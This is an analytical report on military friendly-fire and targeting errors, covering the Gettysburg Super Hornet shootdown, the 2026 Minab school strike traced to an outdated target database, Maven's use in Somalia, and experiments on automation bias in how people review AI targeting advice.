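The Navy released its 152-page investigation in December 2025, with many passages blacked out. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports problems with both systems that should have identified the jets as friendly. Identification friend or foe (IFF) had broken down repeatedly during the deployment. It sometimes showed old replies or failed to match replies with the tracks from Cooperative Engagement Capability, the network that merges the ships' radar data. Link 16, the data link on which friendly aircraft report their position, had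 grown noticeably worse over several weeks. On the evening of the shootdown it was down for about three hours, according to Marine Corps Times.

The operators on watch in Gettysburg did not know the ship's IFF was faulty, because the shift had changed while the jets were returning and nobody had told them, according to The Washington Times (2025). The officers above them had not been properly informed of the failures either. A crew that knows its IFF is broken can disregard a missing reply and look for other evidence, but to the new operators, an aircraft without a friendly reply looked like one that was not friendly.

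Other sources of information were also weak at the time. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar aircraft overhead was having radar problems. Watchstanders believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and the ship's displays tagged the two jets as "unknown".

Part of that ignorance went back weeks, because Gettysburg, which was in charge of the strike group's air defence, had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. It rejoined three days before the shootdown and took no part in planning the attack on the Houthis. The air-defence commander had not fully approved the plan for protecting the jets, and some units never received it. When commanders switched strike jets to hunting drones that night, Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, was surprised enough to call his superiors about it. A staff member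 from the strike group told investigators that the group's joint exercises had been too short for anyone to learn from what went wrong.

### "Stop shooting at us"

On the carrier, a military lawyer on the strike group's staff was the first to notice a sign of the mistake. At 23:25 GMT, the display showed "blue tracks", the colour for friendly forces, where it had shown an enemy cruise missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us."

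Marine Corps Times reports that the battle watch captain, the officer running the staff's watch, gave no order to hold fire, cease fire or break off the engagement for almost five minutes. TWZ reports that people on the cruiser ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The ship launched both missiles within about a minute of each other, so an order could hardly have saved the first jet. A very quick order might have prevented the second launch or diverted the second missile. The third jet and any other aircraft still returning remained at risk for the rest of the five minutes.

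The lawyer could see the error, but ordering the ship to stop was normally the watch captain's job, and the watch captain did not act.

### Who answered for it?

The investigators blamed Hodges most heavily. They concluded that the decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available to him (Breaking Defense, 2025). They held that he could have understood and reduced the problems with the equipment and the crew's skills. But they also wrote that he had little awareness of what was happening around him, that his team could not help him regain it, and that "action at multiple levels" could have prevented the shot. People up and down the chain of command had missed warning signs, kept quiet about their doubts or relied too much on the ship's technology.

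The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, also faulted himself, writing that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the strike group from worn equipment and limited practice. Officers at that level rarely admit such a failure in an accident report. His admission was accurate, because Hodges could not have given his crew more weeks with the carrier.

It is less clear whether the Navy dismissed Hodges. Marine Corps Times says the Navy relieved him in January 2025, a term that can mean dismissal or an ordinary change of command. The Washington Times says he left after a standard two-year tour. The Navy said it had taken "accountability actions" against all the operators involved but refused to name them or describe the penalties. Details of the shootdown had already appeared on social media, and investigators traced the disclosure to some aviators' anger that nobody seemed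 to be held accountable or to be preventing a repeat.

Officials said that the fault in the link between IFF and other systems affected ships across the fleet and was "not just a cruiser issue". By December 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million on correcting Aegis deficiencies and started 15 training initiatives, but officials said the software work was still under way. *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), U.S. Fleet Forces Command's short public account of the shootdown, does not mention these repairs or the failure of the identification equipment. It attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, crew members who did not speak up forcefully and poor cohesion in the group.

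### What the links added and what they hid

Vincennes and Gettysburg both benefited from their data links. Of the units that shared data with Vincennes, only Sides also had the airliner on radar, and its data agreed with that of Vincennes. Link 16 let Gettysburg see friendly jets through the jets' own reports, which should have been a good check on an unidentified radar contact.

Link 11 carried altitudes and labels between the ships, but crew members had to report their doubts by voice. On the frigate USS Sides, two of the watch judged the aircraft to be an Iranian flight carrying pilgrims to Mecca. One remembered telling the officer in charge, who did not remember hearing it. Another witness from Sides judged the aircraft no threat and turned to a different track. People in the ship's control room were shouting about a commercial aircraft. No record shows that any of this reached Captain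 Rogers of Vincennes, who by then had tactical command of Sides.

Rogers also asked the task force commander to approve the engagement, and the commander agreed on condition that Vincennes warn the aircraft first. The commander had no usable live data link of his own, so he relied on Vincennes's mistaken report that the aircraft was an F-14. His approval was therefore not an independent check on the identification.

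On Gettysburg, the trouble was that a failed data link can be hard to notice. When a jet's own reports stop arriving, the screen may not show that anything is missing, and the remaining radar contact appears unidentified. Unlike the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003, which knew it had no data link, Gettysburg's watch believed its link was working. In the critical minute, the carrier's staff were also looking at a different picture from the cruiser's.

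The Vincennes crew needed to know that a track's number had changed, and the Gettysburg crew needed to know that IFF was down. A routine message could have alerted each crew, without better radar or faster software.

### Friendly fire in the 2026 war with Iran

The United States has lost at least four aircraft to friendly fire in the war with Iran. Three were F-15s that went down in the first weeks, according to *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026). The fourth, an Air Force F-16, went down near the coast of Oman on 4 December. Its pilot ejected and is in good condition.

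Central Command gave its first public explanation two days later (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). It preliminarily attributed the crash to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", in airspace where Iranian forces had just launched drones and missiles. It did not say what kind of aircraft that was, and it is unclear whether anything hit the F-16 directly. Earlier that day, *US F-16 That Crashed Near Iran Likely Taken Down by Friendly Fire* (DeCamp, 2026) cited a New York Times report that investigators' leading theory was a shot from a second F-16, and that the alternative was an Iranian missile.

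No one has shown that automation played a role in any of the four losses. "Incorrect targeting" could mean that a pilot misread a radar contact, that an IFF reply failed to arrive, or that another unit passed on a wrong label over a data link. The full investigation into the F-16 loss is still open.

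## How does a false record about a ground target survive to the strike?

Because a building doesn't move, planners may have years to check what it is, whereas the crews of Vincennes and Gettysburg had minutes to work out what they were looking at. On 28 February 2026, the first morning of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, during lessons. A preliminary American inquiry found that US forces had probably fired them by mistake. The building had been part of a naval base until about ten years earlier, and the record that American planners used still listed it as a military target.

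The Pentagon does not appear to have published the inquiry. Most of what the public knows about it comes from unnamed officials, who spoke to several news organisations between March and September.

### A school in the target database

The base belongs to the navy of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the military force that answers to Iran's supreme leader. The New York Times (2026) used satellite images to date the school's separation from the base to between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near the building disappeared, three public entrances opened, and someone painted a sports field on the asphalt and coloured the walls blue and pink. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found a wall between the school and the base from 2015, and separate entrances by early 2016.

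The official American target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering changes by hand. The Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, oversees it and is replacing it with an automated system called MARS. The replacement is years behind schedule, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. In 2020, Congress's auditors pointed to long-standing deficiencies. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

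In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed that the site in Minab had changed and flagged this in a digital tool, but the tool had no link to the target database, so the note never reached commanders. The Decoder reports that at least two intelligence databases have never had such a link. Staff reviewed the building several times without changing its entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency passed its label to US Central Command, where officers used it to produce the coordinates for the missiles.

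Other people still had a chance to notice the mistake. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the usual checks on such a target. The base was probably on a list that the United States had built up over decades and that military lawyers examine. Reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Image-recognition software usually compares old and new satellite pictures only if a reviewer sees something odd and asks for the comparison. Nobody has said whether a reviewer did so for Minab.

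Most of these checks rely on the record without testing it, so the school could pass legal review just as a clinic still listed as a depot could pass validation. An officer who checks the coordinates will confirm that they fall on the listed building, even if its label is wrong. This is a common-cause failure like the one that may have misled the Patriot batteries near Karbala, but here the shared fault was a database label that stayed wrong for a decade.

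### Could old pictures have shown the school?

The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. Its age alone doesn't quite explain the false record. If the figure is right, the images dated from early 2019, about three years after the wall and the entrances appeared, so they already showed the separation. The analyst noticed the changes that same year.

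So the age of the pictures cannot explain the whole mistake. Either nobody looked at them closely or the people who did saw nothing strange. Albergotti's sources called the changes subtle and thought that a reviewer without an older picture to compare would have had little reason to doubt the label. A naval base could also have a sports field and a gate, so the reviewers needed to know that the gate was new or what it was for.

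That information was easy to find. The school had its own website, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. Just Security argues that the strike is hard to reconcile with the legal duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, because the building was fixed and unclassified satellite pictures showed its civilian use.

Officers are supposed to check old DIA data against newer images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Officials told The New York Times that these checks sometimes do not happen in the opening days of a war, and that Iran's navy had long been a low priority for the DIA. That low priority explains a neglected record quite well. The start of the war is a less convincing reason, because staff could have checked a fixed building beforehand, although a first day with 1,000 targets left less time for each one.

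It is also unclear whether Central Command asked for target vetting, a reportedly optional check on the underlying intelligence. One former senior intelligence official found it unthinkable that a commander would skip it on the first day of a new campaign. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

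*Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, in The Jerusalem Post, relays a more damaging account from CNN. Officials said that senior commanders had ignored warnings about out-of-date intelligence on potential targets in Iran. The officials said the commanders did this for "expediency" and that it led directly to the strike. Both this account and the story of a note that commanders never received could be true, though they seem to conflict. Commanders may have known that many records were old without knowing that this building was a school. In that case, the loss of the note kept them from learning about the school, and nobody checked the record because they had ignored the warnings.

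### How many missiles, and how many dead?

Just Security reports that three missiles hit the school compound between about 10:00 and 10:45 a.m., when between 170 and 264 pupils were there. After the first missile, the principal moved children into an interior prayer room and phoned parents to collect them. The second missile hit that room, and the third probably landed close by. Just Security describes the missiles as arriving in rapid succession, but the principal's actions show there must have been some interval between the first two. Investigators would need to know its exact length to judge whether anyone could have stopped the later missiles.

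The weapon was a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that only the United States used in this war. NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) found on 4 March that the attack had hit more of the neighbouring military complex than early reports suggested. NPR already thought outdated targeting information might be to blame.

Early reports put the number of dead at about 165, and Iranian officials said more than 175. Airwars, which records civilian harm, worked for months from public sources and identified 157 of the dead by name. An Associated Press account of that count, relayed in Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*, lists 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults, of whom 26 worked at the school and five were parents. Airwars puts the total between 157 and 168 dead, with 95 to 111 injured. Its count is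 the best documented because it can be checked name by name. According to Frankel (2026), in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, the attack was the deadliest reported strike of the war.

### Did people fail, or the software?

Many critics at first blamed AI, and Klare records their claim that overreliance on it had caused targeting errors in Iran. Central Command was using Maven with Claude built in, and the combined system reportedly suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. In March, officials with knowledge of the inquiry told The New York Times that investigators had looked into whether AI was to blame and thought new technology was an unlikely cause.

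There is a good case that people were at fault. The building stopped being part of the base before Project Maven existed, and the database predates both by decades. Albergotti adds that the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, while the Minab base was a fixed site on an old list. Software might have prevented the strike, since a web search or a comparison of satellite images would probably have revealed the school. Some targeting experts now want every target automatically checked against public services such as Google Maps, with a person examining any mismatch.

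But later reporting again named AI as a factor. In September Bloomberg reported on the findings of an internal Pentagon investigation. A summary of that report in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti on 20 September, *В США выявили цепочку ошибок, приведших к удару по школе в Иране* (2026), lists outdated intelligence, late updates to satellite images and excessive trust in artificial intelligence. An earlier Bloomberg report, which Vedomosti summarised on 27 June, had blamed several intelligence failures on poor coordination between agencies.

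| Date in 2026 | Reported cause | Who reported it, and from whom |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | Outdated DIA data; new technology an unlikely cause | The New York Times, from people briefed on preliminary findings |
| 18 March | People missed changes in imagery and public information | Albergotti, from former officials and people familiar with the campaign |
| Late June | Intelligence failures and poor coordination between agencies | Bloomberg, from unnamed sources, as Vedomosti relays |
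| By mid-July | Commanders ignored warnings of old intelligence | CNN, from officials, as The Jerusalem Post relays |
| 20 September | Old intelligence, late imagery updates, excessive trust in AI | Bloomberg, on an internal Pentagon investigation, as Vedomosti relays |

The March and September accounts can both be true. Software did not create the false label, but people may have checked it less carefully because they trusted the software. Just Security had earlier raised the similar possibility that a system like Maven took in old DIA labels and gave them a "false aura of analytical confidence". If so, the strike would be a case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

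Staff had some reason to expect Maven to flag old intelligence, since Palantir's brochure for a related product advertises such a warning. But that kind of warning can only compare dates. If every review of the building renewed the date on its record, the record could look current even though nobody had looked at the school. A program that reads only the official database would also miss a note in another tool. No public account shows whether Maven gave a warning about the Minab record, or whether it could have.

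AI also matters because it makes more strikes possible. Suppose, to use an invented rate, that one record in 500 is wrong. A force that attacks 50 targets a year from that database will probably go years without a mistake, while one that attacks 1,000 in a day should expect two mistakes that day. The error rate is the same in both cases, but the second force has much less time to learn from its first mistake.

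The Pentagon had also lost people whose work was to protect civilians. ProPublica reported in March that the Pentagon had dissolved its civilian-protection mission before the war, and that Wes Bryant, a senior adviser there, lost his post in the cuts of spring 2025. Zhang (2026), in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, says that Central Command's own team shrank from ten people to one. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, says that the Pentagon also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. The analyst of 2019 questioned a building with a playground, but this changed nothing because the note never reached the target database. A larger team would plausibly have questioned the building too, but its doubts would also have had to reach the database.

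### What has Washington acknowledged?

The US government has publicly admitted very little. President Trump said in early March that Iran had carried out the strike. Two days later he said he did not know enough and would accept the inquiry's results. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified that the investigation was "complex" because the school stood on an active Iranian cruise missile base. The satellite pictures show a wall between the two. On 24 June Trump said, "I don't think it was us."

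On 13 July more than two dozen Democratic senators asked for an unclassified account within a week. They noted that, on the Iranian figures, the strike would be the US military's worst civilian casualty incident since it bombed a shelter in Iraq in 1991, killing more than 400 people. The Pentagon replied that the investigation was still going on (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Five months after the strike, Airwars wrote that the Pentagon had yet to accept responsibility, and the Pentagon does not appear to have done so since.

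Government officials seem to have known much more. CNN's sources said an independent general had sent findings to Central Command in April, and that the command then withheld them so it could examine mistakes going back years. Staff had completed the first two stages of the damage assessment within a week of the strike. By early July nobody had ordered the third stage, in which DIA analysts usually go through all the available intelligence.

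The sources gave different reasons for this. One said the DIA's review could not run alongside the independent investigation. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025, when a DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. The agency's director, Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. Central Command let only a few officers see the interviews with people involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post. Other commanders were still attacking Iran and could have used the interviews to look for similar errors in their own target records.

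### Belgrade in 1999 and Kandahar in 2001

The United States had made a similar mistake in May 1999, when an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, killing three Chinese citizens. The CIA, using outdated maps and poor methods, had mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was "spread thin", according to The New York Times.

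In Belgrade the planners meant to hit a real arms agency but thought it was in a different building. In Minab they had the building's position right, but its description was ten years out of date. In both cases an intelligence agency supplied the record and the military treated it as checked.

Even a record that is only minutes old can be false. On 5 December 2001, near Kandahar in Afghanistan, an American air controller used a portable GPS receiver to work out the position of a Taliban target for a B-52 bomber. The Washington Post reported the following year that the controller then changed the receiver's battery. When the receiver came back on, it displayed its own position, and the controller passed those coordinates to the aircraft. The bomb killed three American soldiers and several of their Afghan allies.

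The coordinates were new, so a warning about old data would not have helped. They were also accurate and correctly formatted, so nothing in the message gave the bomber's crew reason to be suspicious. Someone could have caught the mistake by comparing the target's position with that of the troops who had requested the strike. Similarly, the Minab planners would have learned more from checking one source outside the database than from reviewing the entry several more times.

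### Did Maven make strikes in Somalia more dangerous?

The case of one school cannot show whether targeting software makes such mistakes more or less common. In November 2026 Shabibi, writing for Airwars, tried to find out from the organization's records of American strikes in Somalia. US special forces there received Maven's image-recognition software in December 2017, according to Katrina Manson's book on the project. Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007, so it could compare the two years before the software arrived with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the results, and the last row of the table is derived from them.

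| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths more than tripled, but much of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier death rate per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people (153 × 25/64). So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths are explained by the larger number of strikes, and about 19 by a higher death rate per strike.

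The higher rate, one strike in seven before Maven, is based on only about nine strikes, compared with just over 30 afterwards. Chance alone could easily produce the difference between the two rates. The increase in the number of strikes is much too large to be due to chance, and is what one would expect from a program meant to find more targets more quickly.

The counts are careful but not exact. Airwars grades the local reports it collects, rating a case "fair" if two or more credible sources report it and American forces probably carried out the strike. An older Airwars summary page, *US Forces in Somalia*, gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths for all years from cases that are fair or officially confirmed. The deaths in the new study's two periods add up to 104, so the study probably used a different counting rule or later information. American forces had confirmed five deaths.

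Airwars cannot separate Maven's effect from that of looser strike rules. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 Trump designated parts of Somalia as an "area of active hostilities". This removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Each of these changes could raise both the number of strikes and the harm from each one, even if Maven had no effect.

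The comparison is harder still because the rules were loosened about nine months before Maven arrived. The "before" period therefore mixes about 15 months under the old rules with nine under the new ones. A fairer test would compare only those nine months with the period after Maven arrived, since the looser rules applied in both, but it would include very few strikes. Another test would look at a country where the rules changed in the same way but Maven did not arrive.

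Both tests would also face the problem that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The study compares strikes before and after Maven's arrival, not strikes with and without it. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), the version published by Airwars' partner The Intercept, says it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role from a large enough sample, according to Bot Mutiny. The figures still count against the claim that Maven visibly made strikes safer in Somalia, but they don't show whether it made them more dangerous or whether deaths would have risen even further without it.

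Early versions of the software made mistakes. According to Manson's book, the first models' detection accuracy was below 30 per cent in new terrain under uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 per cent. These figures may not apply to Somalia, since developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there.

In October 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha, the Maven software detected a vehicle that the military's human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, a survivor who lost an arm, said that he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. Both friends died. His account suggests that the software correctly detected the vehicle and that the mistake was about who was in it. Shabibi reports that the US military rejected Barakat's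 claim and never released the results of a second review.

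## Can human reviewers catch errors at this speed?

Staff had reviewed the school in Minab several times before the strike, and a commander ordered the attack on the vehicle at Barisha, so both attacks had some human review. Armed forces do not appear to publish how often such review catches mistakes, so the best evidence comes from experiments. Researchers give people a machine's advice about what or whom to attack, some of it deliberately wrong, and count how often they follow it. In one experiment, people reversed most of the decisions that a robot disputed, while in another, officer cadets almost entirely ignored the machine's advice.

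### Friendly or hostile in ten seconds

In the largest of these experiments, Horowitz and Kahn (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly military aircraft from hostile ones. Participants practised on five pictures and learned after each one whether they were right. They then had 7 or 10 seconds to judge each of ten more pictures, in which part of the aircraft was hidden. In most rounds an adviser gave an opinion, and participants could keep or change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had finished testing and training, and whether the advice was right.

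Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from the AI, the modelled rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI tend to trust it too much.

Changing an answer wasn't always a mistake, though, because about half of the advice was right. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. Among participants who had scored below 60 per cent in practice, changes made on AI advice corrected a mistake about half the time for those with little background in AI and nearly 70 per cent of the time for those with the most.

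Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, a careful person could check the aircraft against a guide. When the AI was wrong in these rounds, their model predicted that 8.3 per cent of cadets would follow it, against 18.2 per cent of the comparison group. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in training, while the comparison group hardly distinguished between the two.

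The difference is probably real, but it may be due as much to who attends West Point as to the training there. Before receiving any advice, the cadets got 77 per cent of the practice task correct, compared with 52 per cent for the public, although the model adjusts for this. The public had also answered three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI tools. The researchers think training is a likely cause but say they cannot prove it.

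They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice equally often, in about 45 per cent of rounds. That figure is hard to interpret because it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct answer and the cadet had nothing to change. For the cadets, it covers 516 rounds, close to the total of about 524 easier rounds in which they received any AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9).

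### When people follow a machine that is wrong

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a drone game that left people much less able to check. The researchers first showed participants pictures of children and of damage from a drone strike so that they would take the game seriously. In the game, participants saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, each marked with an enemy or civilian symbol. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. After a robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

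When the robot disagreed, 135 students changed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases, and 423 adults online did so in 67.3 per cent. The robot's appearance mattered little. A life-size humanoid was no more persuasive than its projection on a screen, and participants still changed 65.1 per cent of their identifications when a plain machine disagreed in a text box. People who felt unsure changed their answers more often. Participants were more reluctant to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, so bad advice to hold fire may be more persuasive than bad advice to shoot.

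The robot gave its opinion after the evidence had disappeared from the screen. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists could still see the images, and many still followed wrong advice. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

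| Group | Faulty advice | Baseline accuracy | Accuracy with the faulty advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Robot disagreed at random | 72.1% | 53.8% |
| Adults online | Robot disagreed at random | 65.0% | 41.3% |
| Inexperienced radiologists | Wrong suggestion | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | Wrong suggestion | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | Wrong suggestion | 82.3% | 45.5% |

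The adults online did worse than chance. Experience clearly helped the radiologists, but even the most experienced got fewer than half of these cases right, though they did this work every day.

### When people ignore or distrust it

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues found no statistically significant effect from machine advice, whether it was correct or wrong. In 2024 they showed 81 Australian officer cadets 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each. The cadets controlled a gun by mouse and decided whether to shoot a person approaching their colleagues. The advice appeared on some clips as labels like those image-recognition software produces, and some of the labels were wrong.

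The cadets could see the person for themselves, and the researchers had warned them that labels might be wrong. With only 81 participants, the study could also have missed a modest effect. But by ignoring the labels, the cadets also missed chances to avoid mistakes. In one set of clips, they were much more likely to decide wrongly about someone carrying a camera than about someone carrying a rifle, and correct labels did not noticeably help.

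A much larger experiment points to distrust of machine advice. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of "algorithmic aversion", a reluctance to rely on a machine's advice. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) explains that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The difference was larger when the strike would do heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

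This is good evidence against the claim that soldiers approve targets simply because a computer proposed them. But it measures willingness to approve targets, not the ability to spot a wrong one. Suppose officers approved 95 per cent of targets from human analysts and 90 per cent from software (invented figures). They would count as averse to the software but could still approve most of its wrong targets. The extra detail presumably made officers more willing to approve the software's targets, which is an improvement only if those targets are right.

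People also defer to human advisers. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians'. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, 28 of those 30 cadets changed again. The dilemma has no correct answer, so these changes are not errors, but they suggest that replacing the software with a human analyst would not by itself make the person giving approval more independent.

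### Do the results apply to trained staff?

The percentages probably do not apply to an operations centre. Holbrook and colleagues say that their game does not resemble real military procedures, and cadets are not experienced targeting analysts. Real staff know their subject, can ask colleagues and may have more than ten seconds.

Other differences make the real job harder. In the aircraft and drone experiments, people gave their own answer before they heard the machine's, but a Maven analyst sees the yellow box on the picture from the start. Nobody in these experiments had to stay alert through a 12-hour shift. About half of the advice was wrong in both experiments, while a useful targeting system would be wrong far less often. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people fail to catch a machine's mistakes more often when it is consistently accurate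 than when its accuracy varies. Better software can therefore make fewer mistakes but leave people worse at catching those that remain.

The experiments also do not cover cases where software removes options before a commander sees them. War on the Rocks (2026) calls this the "triage trap" and distinguishes it from automation bias, because even a more sceptical commander could not choose an option that never appeared.

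Evidence from actual wars is disputed. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* attributes the reported haste of target checks there to a likely mix of automation bias, pressure to approve many targets, and fatigue. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had accepted. If commanders set a low standard, a reviewer can apply it carefully and still approve many wrong targets.

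Trained staff will probably resist bad advice better than the public when they can see clear evidence for themselves. The mammogram results give little reason to expect this when the evidence is ambiguous and the machine has usually been right.

### Can training or design improve checking?

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, trace over-reliance on automation to the user, the system's design and the organisation around it. Their main military example compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis. The Navy's procedures favoured human judgement, while the Army's favoured the machine's, which fits Hawley's account of crews taught to trust the software. The comparison shows that an organisation can change how much its people rely on automation, but not that relying on people is always safer, since the crews of Vincennes and Gettysburg also used Aegis.

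On the Vincennes, the machine's data could have corrected the crew's error. Aegis had the correct altitude for the aircraft when the crew's reports were wrong. The West Point paper overstates this by saying that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, because the system made no such identification.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which one group learned how often an AI was wrong, another learned how often it was right, and a third learned neither. It found that a warning reduces how much people adopt the AI's bias. But a warning can also make people too distrustful, and the Australian cadets may have disregarded even the correct labels because of the warning they received.

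Explanations have mixed effects as well. Research cited in the West Point paper found that the best designs make users check the output, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think for a set time before they see the advice, which reduced over-reliance in a study about planning healthy meals. In their own experiment, however, participants answered before the robot did, and most still changed their answers when the robot's answer differed. Answering first is likely to help more when people can go back to the evidence afterwards.

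### How many minutes does each target get?

A hypothetical team of 20 reviewers, each working a 12-hour shift, would have 14,400 minutes a day (20 × 12 × 60) to review nominated targets. That allows 14.4 minutes per target at 1,000 targets a day and 2.9 minutes at 5,000. These figures assume that reviewers take no breaks and that only one of them checks each target. Having a second reviewer check every target would halve the time available for each review.

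Most of the work may be routine, but a doubtful target can take much longer than average. Suppose it takes 30 minutes to compare old and new satellite pictures of a building and search public sources for its present use. If the team did nothing else, it could complete 480 such checks a day, enough for almost half of 1,000 targets but fewer than one in ten of 5,000. Someone would have to choose which targets got the full check, probably those that looked suspicious. But a wrong label that has gone unchallenged for years, like the one on the school in Minab, may not look suspicious.

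A fast campaign can still allow unhurried review. American forces struck an average of about 340 targets a day in Iran, a rate that would give this team 42 minutes to review each one. But if nominations rise to 5,000 a day, the force needs 100 reviewers to keep the original 14.4 minutes for each.

### Four checks that share one database

Armies rely on several checks because one person may catch a mistake that another missed. Suppose, again using invented figures, that 1,000 nominations a day contain 20 errors and that each target passes through four checks. If each check catches 80 per cent of errors, independently of the others, an error has a 0.16 per cent chance of passing all four (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). On average, 0.032 errors a day get through, or about one a month.

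Now suppose that half of the errors come from a database that three of the checks rely on, so those three cannot detect them. Only the fourth check can catch these ten errors, and it misses two. All four checks work on the other ten errors and catch almost all of them. About two errors a day therefore get through, more than 60 times as many as before, even though every target still has four approvals.

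This is a common-cause failure. The figure would stay at about two a day even if the three dependent checks performed perfectly, or if a fifth check were added that used the same database. A fifth check with its own evidence and the same 80 per cent success rate would cut it to 0.4 a day.

The 80 per cent catch rate may also be too high. Very experienced radiologists got the right answer 45.5 per cent of the time when given a wrong suggestion. If each check caught errors at that rate, about 1.8 errors a day would pass four fully independent checks.

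Analysts who learned their job on the same software may make the same mistakes even if they work separately and don't share a database. In the experiments reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away, and in one experiment the number of errors did not fall.

### Does speed leave more time for judgment?

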